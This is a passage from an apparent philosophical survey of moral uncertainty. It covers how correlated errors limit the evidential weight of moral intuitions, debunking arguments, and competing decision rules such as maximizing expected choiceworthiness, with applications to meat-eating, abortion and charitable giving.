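Many real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some bias makes every case of this type look bad for the theory, whether or not the theory is true. Otherwise, each intuition independently has a one-in-eight chance of being wrong. A single hostile intuition still has a probability of 0.3 if the theory is true and 0.9 if it is false. But three of them now lower her credence only to 0.215, and ten bring it back up to about 0.33. Ten unbiased intuitions would probably have included an exception or two, so their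 unanimity suggests bias.

Beckstead uses the point about shared errors against philosophers who multiply examples. Robert Nozick's experience machine is a well-known objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life go well. The machine would give people any pleasant experiences they liked, but most people would not want to spend their lives in it. Many similar machines are easy to invent, and hedonism may seem to conflict with our intuitions about all of them. But if a single bias affects all those intuitions, a dozen conflicts are not much stronger evidence against hedonism than one.

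### The ceiling on confidence

Beckstead illustrates the difference with two compasses. The first points north on average. Any single reading may be off by up to 90 degrees, but it is as likely to err left as right, and the errors are independent, so someone who keeps reading it can work out where north is. The second compass's needle hovers around a direction taken from a single reading of the first. This compass is better than nothing, but no number of readings will correct the error in its setting.

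Mathematical reasoning has the same weakness. Beckstead imagines someone who can't prove theorems and has an imperfect test for whether a function is continuous. If the test fails 20% of the time at random, she can run it a hundred times on the same function, get the right answer about eighty times, and be very confident in the majority answer. If it always fails on certain types of function and she doesn't know which, repeating it is useless.

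Intuitions about how valuable something is can be partly independent and partly not. Let each of n intuitions have an error with variance σ², and let the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Each error then behaves as if it had a common part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks the private parts but leaves the common one alone:

Variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

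The variance never falls below ρσ², however large n becomes. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) asked how many independent sources are as informative as a given set of dependent ones. When all the sources are equally correlated, the answer is n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], which never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Number of intuitions | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.6 |
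|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of only 0.2, a hundred intuitions provide less evidence than five independent ones. A Bayesian would also shift their average toward her prior, and shift it further when more variance remains.

It is hard to say what ρ is for moral intuitions. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu cite correlations between experts' judgments of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling, and they trace such correlations partly to shared information and training. These figures don't measure shared error directly, since experts may also agree because they are right. But people who grew up in the same culture with the same evolved psychology could easily share errors too. They would gain more confidence from intuitions with different causes than from more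 intuitions of the same kind.

### Evidence of moral error

This matters mainly if intuitions are often wrong. Beckstead gives three kinds of evidence that they are, and that their errors run in the same direction.

Whole societies have confidently accepted the mistreatment of slaves, women, children, racial minorities, gay people and animals. Philosophers often did no better. Aristotle endorsed slavery, Heidegger was a Nazi, and Kant defended appalling opinions about women and about children born outside marriage, although Mill saw through many of the errors of his time. Beckstead infers from this history that people today probably make similar mistakes. The old mistakes may have come from ignorance of facts that are now better known, and he accepts that people should expect less error now. But he cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that people tend to reach a moral verdict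 emotionally and find reasons for it afterward. If so, someone who can no longer say that animals don't feel pain may find another excuse for mistreating them.

This argument has to rely on some moral judgments to show that others are wrong. Anyone who calls the defense of slavery an error is relying on their own view that slavery is wrong, and they are right to be very confident in that view. So the record of past moral errors is a better reason to distrust particular kinds of intuition, especially those that suit the people who have them, than to distrust all intuitions equally.

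In psychological experiments, people will pay about as much to spare 9,000 people a kidney stone as to spare 90,000, when they consider the two options separately. In another study, participants compared two programs that would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera. They preferred the one that served a camp of 11,000 to the one that served a camp of 250,000, apparently because it saved a larger share of the camp. In a third, people were more willing to help one child identified by name and picture than eight unidentified children. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that even professional philosophers' verdicts on moral test cases depended on the order in which they read the cases.

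Calling these patterns biases is again a moral judgment, though an easy one in the kidney stone case. Beckstead objects that if the share of a camp really did matter, Oxfam could strengthen his obligations by dividing a large camp into small ones. He also expects that many moral biases remain undiscovered, because they are harder to detect than mistakes about facts or about one's own interests. Similarly, if a child spills large and small pellets on a carpet, the large ones turn up first, but that is no reason to think that few small ones are left.

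The philosophical evidence is that some very convincing judgments contradict each other. In Derek Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, population A consists of 10 billion people with a very high quality of life. A+ adds a separate group of 10 billion whose lives are less good but still very good. In B, the same 20 billion people are all equally well off, with the first group much worse off than in A+ and the second group better off by even more. Many philosophers judge that A is better than B, that B is better than A+, and that A+ is not worse than A. But if the first two judgments are right, A should be better than A+, which contradicts the third.

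At least one of the four claims here, which include the principle that "better than" is transitive, is false. Under probability theory, a person's credences in the four can therefore add up to at most 3. If she began with a credence of 0.95 in each, she has to lower them by a total of at least 0.8.

Larry Temkin's paradoxes involve more claims, so each claim has to lose less credence. In one example, two people receive painful electric shocks for nine years. Each later step doubles the number of people and shortens the shocks by a tenth, which seems to make things worse. By the 200th alternative, about 10⁶⁰ people each suffer for less than a quarter of a second, which seems better than the start. The paradox involves 201 claims: the 199 comparisons between neighbors, the comparison between the two ends, and transitivity. Someone could consistently give each claim a credence of 0.995. But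 the 199 comparisons are so alike that they are probably all true or all false. If she treats them as one claim, she has three claims whose credences can add up to at most 2.

A few philosophers found most of these contradictions, so Beckstead expects there are many more. He concludes that no theory will fit all of people's firmest convictions, at least in population ethics. If so, it would be unfair to reject a complete theory for having some implausible implications, because a vaguer theory has them too and they are just harder to see.

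### Learning where an intuition came from

General evidence of error doesn't identify which intuitions to doubt. Debunking arguments are meant to do that by explaining where a particular moral belief came from. As Hanson notes, every intuition has some cause, so having a cause can't by itself be a reason for doubt. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo works out when learning the cause of a belief should lower our credence in it, and by how much.

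Yeo treats an intuition like a positive result on a medical test. Its true positive rate is the probability of having the intuition if the moral claim is true, and its false positive rate is the probability of having it if the claim is false. In the main example, the prior is 0.5 and the two rates are 0.9 and 0.1, so the intuition raises credence in the claim to 0.9. A person who then learns of a debunking story revises one or both rates and recalculates from the same prior.

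| What the person learns | True positive rate | False positive rate | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| She could easily have lacked the intuition even if the claim were true | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| She might well have had it even if the claim were false | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The intuition tends to point the wrong way | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

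The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, which starts at 9. Cutting the true positive rate by 0.4 lowers the ratio to 5, while raising the false positive rate by the same amount lowers it to 1.8. Yeo proves that a small change in the false positive rate always has a larger effect than an equal change in the true positive rate, if the intuition was initially evidence for the claim. When the two rates are equal, the intuition provides no evidence and the credence returns to the prior.

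Hanson lists two signs of error that fit this scheme. One is an accidental origin. If a person learned that an experimenter had produced her moral intuitions at random, she would have no reason to think true claims were more likely than false ones to seem true to her. The other is a hidden bias toward oneself or one's group. Slaveholders could sincerely feel that slaves could not manage freedom, but they would have had a motive to feel this whether or not it was true.

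The lottery winner's sense that she owes more to her family than to strangers is a milder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* raises the possibility that such intuitions come partly from an evolved tendency to favor relatives. She would presumably have that tendency even if she had no special obligations to her family, which raises the false positive rate and should lower her credence in the family view. If Yeo's numbers applied to her, her credence would fall from 0.9 to 0.64, so she would still think the view more likely true than false.

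A debunking argument therefore doesn't affect everyone. Someone who already took family feeling to be a poor guide, and used the lower ratio from the start, has nothing to correct. Someone who had given an intuition almost no weight might even learn from its history that it deserved more. Yeo also criticizes debunkers who conclude that people should suspend judgment. They can justifiably say that confidence should fall by some amount, but the resulting level of confidence also depends on the prior.

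The calculation assumes that the debunking story bears on the moral claim only through the intuition. Some defenders of morality deny this. David Enoch argues that evolution favors beliefs that promote survival, and that survival is generally good, so an evolved belief has some chance of being true. In the third row of the table, if the story itself raised the prior from 0.5 to 0.6, the final credence would be 0.73 instead of 0.64. But this reply depends on the premise that survival is good, which a debunker may also question, and its proponents usually say the connection between evolved beliefs and moral truth could be weak.

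Someone who doubts an intuition because of its origins may also count the same flaw twice. An intuition may have an immediate psychological cause, such as a gut reaction to physical contact, and a remote evolutionary one. Elizabeth O'Neill argues that the remote cause matters only as evidence about how reliable the immediate one is. Someone who already knows how reliable the gut reaction is should not lower her credence in the intuition again when she learns that the reaction evolved.

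### Who supplies the likelihoods?

The likelihoods used so far are made up, and real ones are hard to find. Beckstead says that likelihoods raise no deep philosophical problem, because each hypothesis about the errors in our intuitions determines what they are, but somebody still has to choose the hypotheses. A doctor can measure a test's true positive rate by trying it on patients already known to have the disease. Philosophers have no list of moral questions with known answers on which to test intuitions, and they would have to rely on intuition to make one.

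Disagreement helps a little in estimating how often moral intuitions are wrong, because it puts a lower limit on the error rate. If 80% of people condemn an act, 20% approve of it and only one side can be right, then at least 20% of them are wrong, whichever side is right. We can't infer an upper limit from agreement, because everyone could be making the same mistake. Williamson cites recent studies in which philosophers' verdicts on most thought experiments match other people's fairly well. This makes personal quirks an unlikely source of error, but he thinks people can still make the same errors by relying on the same mental shortcuts.

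The result can depend heavily on the choice of likelihoods. In the earlier example, an intuition that counted against the theory had a probability of 0.3 if the theory was true, and the posterior was 0.25. A defender of the theory who said 0.6 would get 0.4, and a critic who said 0.1 would get 0.1. Yeo warns against taking exact values seriously and suggests trying a range of them. If the debunked false positive rate in the family case were from 0.3 to 0.7, the final credence would lie between 0.75 and 0.56. That range is imprecise, but it would still rule out both keeping a credence of 0.9 and abandoning the family view altogether.

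### Does relying on priors just restate a hunch?

Suppose two people consider the same three intuitions that count against a theory, and one starts with a credence of 0.9 in the theory and the other with 0.1. If the errors in the intuitions are independent, the first person's credence drops to 0.25, and she now thinks the theory is probably false. If all three intuitions come from a single source, her credence drops only to 0.75, and she still thinks the theory is probably true. So the more the errors overlap, the less the evidence can settle disagreements between people with different priors.

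Beckstead admits that priors depend partly on guesswork. A guess that morality is simple, or that only consequences matter, comes from the same mind as intuitions about trolleys, and he says that judgments about general principles are also less reliable than most people believe. Someone who relies on her priors because of evidence that intuitions err may therefore just be favoring her abstract intuitions over her concrete ones.

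She could reply that simplicity is more than a hunch. Williamson, following Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, argues that scientists prefer simple curves because these are harder to fit to the data, which reduces the distorting effect of errors and leads to better predictions. Philosophers could similarly build a moral theory on some intuitions and test it against intuitions about new cases. An overfitted theory would probably do badly. But the test would detect only scattered errors. If everyone neglects large numbers, a theory that shares this neglect will predict new intuitions very well. It is also not obvious that the moral truth is simple, and Beckstead notes that Thomas Nagel and Temkin both doubt that simplicity counts for much in ethics.

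Hanson's advice depends less on priors about whole theories. He suspects that intuitions about health care go wrong because caring for the sick once served to show loyalty to allies. He suggests giving those intuitions less weight, finding the principles that best fit intuitions from other parts of life, and applying those principles to health care. People must judge which intuitions are suspect, but they can at least investigate where an intuition came from. The approach fails if they come to distrust most moral intuitions, and the result then depends again on priors that perhaps nobody can justify.

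### Can one counterexample refute a theory?

Critics of the whole approach can argue that some intuitions are too strong to dismiss as noise. *Evolution and Moral Intuition* observes that even most hard-line utilitarians, when pressed, find the standard counterexamples to their theory extremely persuasive. Many philosophers hold that a theory can be no more plausible than its least plausible implication.

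In one sense this is true. If theory A implies claim B, then A can't be more probable than B. But the principle applies to B's probability given all the evidence, not to how plausible B seems when considered alone. Beckstead asks about a counterexample produced by a process that is right 60% of the time. By itself, it would limit the theory's probability to 40%. But if other evidence had already given the theory a credence of 0.8, the counterexample would lower that only to about 0.73, since the process would produce it with probability 0.4 if the theory is true and 0.6 if it is false. The counterexample would then have at most a 0.27 probability of being correct, because the theory's success elsewhere counts against it.

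If the process were right 99% of the time, the same calculation would reduce the theory's probability to about 0.04. So a Bayesian can accept that a single counterexample is decisive, as long as the intuition behind it would be very unlikely to arise if the theory were true. Beckstead gives an example from Parfit. In Hell One, some people suffer greatly. Hell Two contains the same people with the same suffering, plus many others who suffer slightly less. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, implies that Hell Two is better.

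He thinks people who had not considered such cases should reject the theory because of this, for three reasons. They never meant it to have this implication. They found it attractive when thinking about happy lives, where quality can seem to matter more than quantity, so this case is very different from the ones they had relied on. And almost everyone is sure that adding miserable lives makes things worse, other things being equal.

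The man on the bridge is harder to judge. The feeling against pushing him is strong and widespread, but such feelings can persist even when someone has good reason to distrust them, as optical illusions do. Still, pointing out that intuitions are sometimes wrong isn't enough, since that would excuse any theory from any objection. Williamson sets a higher standard for dismissing intuitions in a parallel debate about knowledge. Most philosophers gave up the theory that knowledge is justified true belief because a justified belief can be true only by luck, as when someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Weatherson (2003), in *What good are counterexamples?*, argued that intuitions about these cases may be mistaken, because respecting them would mean trading a simple and largely successful theory for a complicated one. Williamson answers that anyone who blames a mental shortcut should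 say what it is, show independently that people use it, and show that it produces the verdict in question. He knows of no promising attempt to do this for knowledge, and he gives reasons for rejecting the theory that don't depend on the lucky cases.

A utilitarian who wants to dismiss the feeling about the bridge could try to meet this standard, perhaps with evidence that people react more to the physical contact than to the death. Claiming that the feeling evolved isn't enough, because evolution presumably also helped shape her conviction that five deaths are worse than one.

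## Should a theory's stakes count as well as its probability?

Once a person has moral credences, she needs a rule for acting on them. MEC uses both how likely each theory is and how much is at stake according to it. Two simpler rules use only the probabilities. Under My Favorite Theory, she should follow the moral theory she thinks most likely. Under My Favorite Option, she should choose the option most likely to be permissible, taking all the theories together.

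The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which both rules seem to give the wrong answer. A person is 49% confident that some species of animal has moral standing, meaning that harm to its members matters in its own right. She can do something that would benefit a human being very slightly but harm these animals massively. She thinks it 51% likely that the animals lack moral standing and the act is right, so under both rules she should go ahead.

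Suppose the benefit is worth 1 and the harm, if the animals have standing, is worth −1000. Under MEC, the act's expected choiceworthiness compared with doing nothing is 1 − 0.49 × 1000 = −489, so she should not do it. With these numbers, MEC would forbid the act whenever her credence that the animals have standing is above 0.1%, which may seem too cautious. Someone can think it reckless to ignore a 49% chance of an atrocity and still doubt that very small chances should determine what she does, a problem discussed in a later section.

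One attraction of the simpler rules is that they don't require anyone to compare the size of a wrong on one theory with the size of a wrong on another. Some philosophers think such comparisons are impossible.

### Following the likeliest theory

Gracely's early proposal was a version of My Favorite Theory, and Gustafsson and Torpman defended a more careful version in 2014. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, describe problems with the simple version. If a tie leaves people free to follow either theory, someone evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view could sabotage abortion clinics on Wednesday, as the pro-life view permits, and punish himself for it on Thursday, as the pro-choice view permits. Another problem arises when the favorite theory permits two options and a less likely theory forbids one of them. The simple rule ranks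 the options equally, even though only one is certain to be permissible.

Gustafsson and Torpman fixed both problems. When theories tie, a person has to stick with the one she has been following, and when her favorite theory doesn't settle the matter, she consults her second favorite, then her third, and so on.

Deciding what counts as one theory is harder. Suppose someone has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a view that forbids killing, and she can save ten people by killing one. Under My Favorite Theory, she should kill the one. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, which she finds equally likely. She now has 30% credence in each version, so her favorite theory is the one that forbids killing, and she should let the ten die. Yet both versions of utilitarianism still favor killing the one, and she has learned nothing that bears on whether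 it is wrong.

Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one only if the person is certain that they will never differ on what she should do. This makes the counting less arbitrary, but it leaves almost everyone with a tiny credence in their favorite theory. MacAskill and Ord imagine Tracy, who is 98% confident in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she divides her credence among 98 versions, with 1% in each. The other 2% is in utilitarianism, which makes it her favorite theory. She can choose either a larger total benefit shared unequally or a slightly smaller one shared equally. The equal distribution is better according to all 98 versions of prioritarianism, but she has to follow utilitarianism and choose the unequal one, even though she is 98% sure that this is wrong.

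Grouping theories before comparing their plausibility would help Tracy. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) proposed a variant that groups all theories whose values can be compared on the basis of their content, then follows the most plausible group. The 98 versions of prioritarianism would presumably fall into one group. But this variant already averages across theories to some extent, so it loses much of the original rule's simplicity.

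Gustafsson later abandoned My Favorite Theory for another reason. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) argues that it can lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite choices, according to every theory she takes seriously. In an invented example, a charity trustee has a credence of 0.6 in a utilitarian view and 0.4 in an egalitarian one. She will vote on two projects, and rejecting a project has a value of 0 on both views.

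| Option | Utilitarian view | Egalitarian view |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the growth project (this month) | +1 | −10 |
| Accept the equality project (next month) | −10 | +1 |

Between the votes she will read a book about equality. She expects it to leave her credence in the utilitarian view at either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability. If she follows her favorite theory, she will accept the growth project now and, if the book changes her mind, the equality project later as well.

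The book is less likely to turn her against the utilitarian view if that view is true. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it will do so is one in three if the utilitarian view is true and three in four if the egalitarian view is true. The expected value of her plan is therefore 1 − 10/3, or about −2.3, on the utilitarian view, and −10 + 3/4 = −9.25 on the egalitarian view. She would do better on both views by rejecting both projects, and she can work this out before the first vote. Under MEC, she would have rejected them, provided that the two columns use the same unit. The growth project, for example, has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4.

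Tarsney's pooling doesn't avoid the difficulty. Gustafsson points out that the argument also applies to the coarse-grained rule when the theories can't be compared, since each theory then forms its own pool.

### Doing what is probably permissible

My Favorite Option avoids the problem of counting theories. Tracy would choose the equal distribution because she is 98% sure that it is permissible, and splitting prioritarianism into a thousand versions would not change her choice. In the trustee's case, though, My Favorite Option leads to the same bad choice as My Favorite Theory, because with only two theories, the option most likely to be permissible is the one that the more probable theory favors.

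Which option is most likely to be right also depends on how people count the options. Suppose a woman is 60% confident that she should give away a bonus and 40% confident that she should keep it. If "give it away" counts as one option, it is the most likely to be right. But if she counts giving to each of ten causes as a separate option, and thinks each is 6% likely to be right, then keeping the money is the most likely to be right.

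Even when the list of options is fixed, the rule can lead someone from one option through others and back to the first. MacAskill and Ord describe Ursula, who has nearly equal credences in three theories that each rank the same four options differently.

| Theory | Her credence | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 33% | A | A′ | C | B |
| Theory 2 | 33% | C | B | A | A′ |
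| Theory 3 | 34% | B | A | A′ | C |

Ursula has A and can swap it for B. Theories 2 and 3 favor B, so B is 67% likely to be the right choice, and she swaps. She then swaps B for C, which theories 1 and 2 favor, and C for A′, which theories 1 and 3 favor. After three swaps, each probably right, she has an option that is worse than A on every theory. Further offers of the same kind could leave her with something very bad.

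The rule goes wrong here because it depends only on how much of her credence favors each swap, not on how large the gains and losses are. Another of MacAskill and Ord's cases shows why the sizes matter even in a single choice. Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte. The whole dose would either save Anne but leave her with a disability, at a welfare level of 50, or cure Charlotte completely, at a level of 100. Half each would save both, at a level of 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

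| Option | Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing | Charlotte's welfare counts fully | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the dose | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the dose is a moral version of giving Jill's patient drug A. Susan is certain that it isn't the best option, because each view ranks another option slightly higher, but either alternative risks a serious wrong. If she should split the dose, then any rule that always selects an option some theory ranks best is incorrect. That excludes My Favorite Theory and My Favorite Option.

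The case is strong evidence that the size of the stakes matters, but weaker evidence for MEC in particular. Susan would also split the dose if she followed a more cautious rule that gave extra weight to the worst possible result.

### The analogy with empirical uncertainty

The argument for averaging relies on an analogy between moral and empirical uncertainty. Kaczmarek and Lloyd set it out in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options* with two premises: people should handle moral uncertainty in the same way as empirical uncertainty, and they should handle empirical uncertainty by maximizing expected value. It follows that they should handle moral uncertainty by maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

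MacAskill and Ord support the first premise with the earlier appeal to consistency, arguing that ethics shouldn't need its own decision theory because no other subject does. They add an example to show that the necessity of moral truths makes no difference to how people should act. Suppose someone offers a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. A person who hasn't worked out the digit should have a credence of about 0.1 and be willing to pay up to $1.

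*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) raises three objections to the analogy. The authors think these objections show that the matter is still open, but don't think they refute MEC.

The most important difference between gambling and moral uncertainty is that gamblers have a common measure. The possible outcomes at a casino table are all amounts of money, and possible plays in American football can be compared by the points they gain or lose. Philosophers disagree about whether rival moral theories share such a scale. An absolutist theory may sort acts only into permitted and forbidden, while some forms of utilitarianism only rank outcomes as better or worse. MEC's defenders already allow for this by restricting the rule to theories that can be compared. If few theories can be compared, the analogy with gambling may hold but have little use.

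They also think moral uncertainty calls for a good compromise between theories more than for a good gamble. MacAskill himself has compared the problem to social choice, where a group of people with conflicting preferences looks for the best compromise. This comparison suggests using a bargaining model instead, but it doesn't show that the original model is wrong. Susan's choice can be described equally well as a compromise between two views of chimpanzees or as a sensible bet.

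Their last point is about dividing resources. Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favors deworming pills for distant children and one that favors local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues feel that she should split the money in proportion to her credences. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in the theory favoring deworming and 0.4 in the other, and each theory values a dollar to its preferred cause five times as much as a dollar to the alternative. If d is the percentage she gives to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

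0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This keeps rising until d reaches 100, so MEC tells her to give everything to deworming.

That conclusion may well feel wrong, but expected value implies the same thing when the uncertainty is purely empirical. If Jane were sure that only saving lives mattered but unsure which of two charities saved more per dollar, she would maximize the expected number of lives saved by giving all her money to one charity. Many people would want to split the money in that case too. So the example may be a reason to doubt expected value in general, but it is weaker evidence that moral uncertainty is special.

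### Do moral beliefs matter at all?

Externalists reject all three rules. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs or evidence about non-moral facts, not on her moral credences. On this view, if animals have no moral standing, a diner who suspects that they do has no reason to act on her suspicion.

MacAskill and colleagues offer a simple case on the other side. Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better on one view and no worse on the other, so it seems she would be making some kind of mistake if she ordered the foie gras, even if animals don't matter. Tarsney defends a general principle that would explain this, which is that the rational choice for a person depends on her beliefs about the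 value of her options.

Externalists have three main arguments. One, from Weatherson, is about motives. He says that a person who adjusts her behavior to her moral credences must want to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks this is a kind of fetish, because good people care about the things that make acts right, such as the welfare of their friends, and not about rightness as such.

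Sepielli's account of moral probability suggests an answer to the charge that moral hedging is a fetish. On his view, someone who thinks a chicken's suffering might matter can decide what to eat by thinking about the chicken, without examining her own credences. Her motive may then be the same kind of concern for the chicken that she would have if she were certain, only weaker. This reply is most convincing when the doubt is about something a person can care about directly. It is less clear what motivates someone who hedges between two abstract theories of justice, though it still seems harsh to call her motive a fetish when she wants to avoid wronging anyone.

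Weatherson also appeals to a case about self-interest, in which Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. Bob knows the art is beautiful but that he won't enjoy it. He gives a little credence to the view that appreciating beauty would make his life better even without enjoyment, but this view is false. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. MacAskill and Ord answer that it is hard to imagine Bob would give up nothing by visiting, since he could spend the time on something he enjoys. If he had two equally long routes home and one passed great architecture, they think he should take that one.

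Harman argues that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, someone who did something terrible in the sincere belief that it was right would have an excuse. She denies that ignorance of basic moral principles excuses anyone. Sepielli makes blame depend on whether the person's confidence was well grounded, which seems to excuse someone whose evidence really did point the wrong way. Harman would presumably not accept that. Taking moral uncertainty seriously can even make people more blameworthy. Alexander Guerrero's rule "Don't Know, Don't Kill" implies that a person can be to blame for killing something that might have moral status, even if she was not to blame for failing to know that it did.

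Hedden objects that the project isn't feasible, because any rule that weighs the stakes has to compare them across theories, and he thinks nobody can do this. The next section considers whether he is right. Even if he is, moral beliefs can still matter. Jane can see that the risotto is the safer choice without knowing how bad it would be to eat foie gras.

Podgorski reversed the argument in 2020 by showing that ignoring moral beliefs can lead to acts that are certain to be worse than an available alternative. This can happen when a person's moral and empirical beliefs depend on each other. Suppose a cook is deciding whether to serve fish or vegetables. A friend who knows all the moral and empirical facts tells her that vegetables are the better choice but doesn't say why. The cook can think of two explanations, and she should serve vegetables under both. She is 90% confident that fish matter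 morally and this fish is fresh, and 10% confident that fish don't matter morally but this one has gone bad.

Now suppose that fish don't matter. An externalist has to combine this moral truth with the cook's credence of 0.1 that the fish is bad. If serving fresh fish is better than serving vegetables by 10, and serving bad fish is worse by 50, then serving fish has an expected advantage of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. On this view, the cook should serve the fish, although she is certain that this is the worse choice. The fish will in fact poison her guests, because if fish don't matter, the friend's advice can only mean that this one is bad.

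An externalist could reply that the cook should use the credence she would have if she knew the moral truth, which is certainty that the fish is bad. This gives the right answer, but she would have to act on a belief she doesn't have and can't reach without settling the moral question. Externalism was supposed to account for the limits of people's factual knowledge, and here it no longer does.

### Meat, abortion and moral risk

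If stakes count, some practical conclusions seem to follow quickly. In an earlier example, eating meat had a value of 10 if it was permissible and −100 if it wasn't. If p is a person's credence that it is wrong, the expected choiceworthiness of eating meat is 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, which is negative whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Many people who eat meat would admit to at least that much doubt, so they should stop, even if they are fairly confident that it is permissible.

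*Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2019) quotes several writers who make the same kind of argument about abortion but reach conclusions of different strength. Lockhart concluded that not having an abortion is the reasonable choice in the vast majority of situations. Dan Moller claimed only that most people have a moral reason, and probably not a weak one, to avoid an abortion. Pope John Paul II went furthest and held that the mere probability that a human person is involved is enough to justify an absolute prohibition. His argument isn't an application of MEC, because it doesn't weigh the harms of prohibiting abortion.

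Because of those burdens, a person also has to estimate the stakes on both sides and can't rely on an argument from safety alone. Some versions of these arguments treat abstaining as the safe choice, like Jane's risotto, because they assume that vegetarianism or having a child is certainly permissible. MacAskill objects that people have reasons of self-interest as well as moral ones. Someone who likes meat has some reason to eat it, and if animals don't matter, nothing outweighs that reason. The reasons against continuing an unwanted pregnancy are far weightier.

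Weatherson worried that the conclusions were so striking that people would reject the premises instead. Guerrero prefers a different rule from maximizing expected moral value, partly because of cases like abortion. MacAskill and Ord think using unwelcome conclusions as objections can involve double counting. If someone is sure that eating meat is fine, her credences should already reflect this, so it would be a mistake to count that conviction again as evidence against MEC.

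MacAskill and Ord apply the same reasoning to giving money away. Peter Singer argued that failing to donate to the very poor is as bad as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and Ord put the cost of doing as much good as saving a child's life at about $3,400. Most people think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much to rescue a drowning child, and MacAskill and Ord think it would still be wrong if the money bought only a one-in-ten chance of rescue. This suggests that the stakes if Singer is right are at least ten times as large as the stakes if he is wrong, so anyone with a credence of about 10% in his conclusion should give. They are less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance, so someone whose credence is below 1% may be free to spend the money on herself.

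Kaczmarek and Lloyd think that MEC handles large personal sacrifices badly. In their example, someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing five strangers by putting her legs in its path. Common sense treats this as heroic but optional. But MEC selects exactly one option unless two tie, so it either requires her to sacrifice her legs or forbids it, even if she is nearly certain that either choice is permissible. Kaczmarek and Lloyd propose a modified rule that separates reasons that can justify an act from reasons that can require one.

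MacAskill has a more general complaint about the practical arguments, which is that they consider one moral issue at a time. Someone who is unsure whether animals matter is probably unsure about other things too, and these doubts interact. Suppose a diner is 20% confident that eating beef is wrong. With the earlier values, its expected choiceworthiness is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so she should give it up. Then she remembers that she also takes seriously the view that creating good lives makes the world better. If beef cattle have lives worth living, and people who buy beef cause more cattle to exist, then eating beef might be good precisely because animals matter. Suppose she moves 8 of the 20 percentage points to this possibility and gives it a value of +100:

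0.8 × 10 − 0.12 × 100 + 0.08 × 100 = +4

She may now eat the beef. The same consideration could count against eating animals whose lives are so bad that it would be better not to create them. It also applies to other topics, such as abortion. If abortion is bad because it prevents a good life, then deciding not to conceive seems bad for the same reason, and few people who argue from moral risk would accept that.

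Money creates another interaction. MacAskill cites an estimate by GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, that about $3,200 can do as much good as saving a life in a poor country. A strict vegetarian diet that cost an extra $1.53 a week would cost about that much over 40 years. On a view that puts great weight on saving lives, the person might do better to eat whatever is cheapest and donate the difference. (This matters only if she would really donate it.)

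This doesn't show that eating meat is fine, and many people would still conclude from a full calculation that they should avoid at least some kinds of meat. But nobody can reach that conclusion just by multiplying the probability that eating meat is wrong by a large number for how wrong it would be. MacAskill adds that people can reasonably disagree about how to compare the stakes on different theories, which makes the result even less certain.

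### Uncertainty about the rule itself

A person may be unsure whether to use MEC, My Favorite Theory or some other rule. If she should take account of her doubts about morality, it seems she should also take account of her doubts about these rules. She then needs a further rule for choosing between them, and she may be unsure about that one too. Weatherson argues that this regress is fatal to the project of finding rules for moral uncertainty.

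Sepielli replies that the regress threatens nearly everyone. Someone who thinks people should take account only of factual uncertainty still needs a rule for doing so, such as maximizing expected value or being more cautious than that, and she can be unsure which rule is right. If an unsettled rule can't guide action, she is stuck too. Only those who want a rule for assigning blame may have a good place to stop the regress, because whether someone deserves blame may not depend on how likely she thought the rule was to be right.

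He also answers the worry that rules at different levels will conflict. He treats each level as the best attempt to comply with the level below. A person who is certain about a rule at some level can follow it. She needs to look to a higher level only if she is uncertain, because then the rule can't guide her. So although the correct rules at two levels may recommend different acts, she will never see herself as facing a conflict between them.

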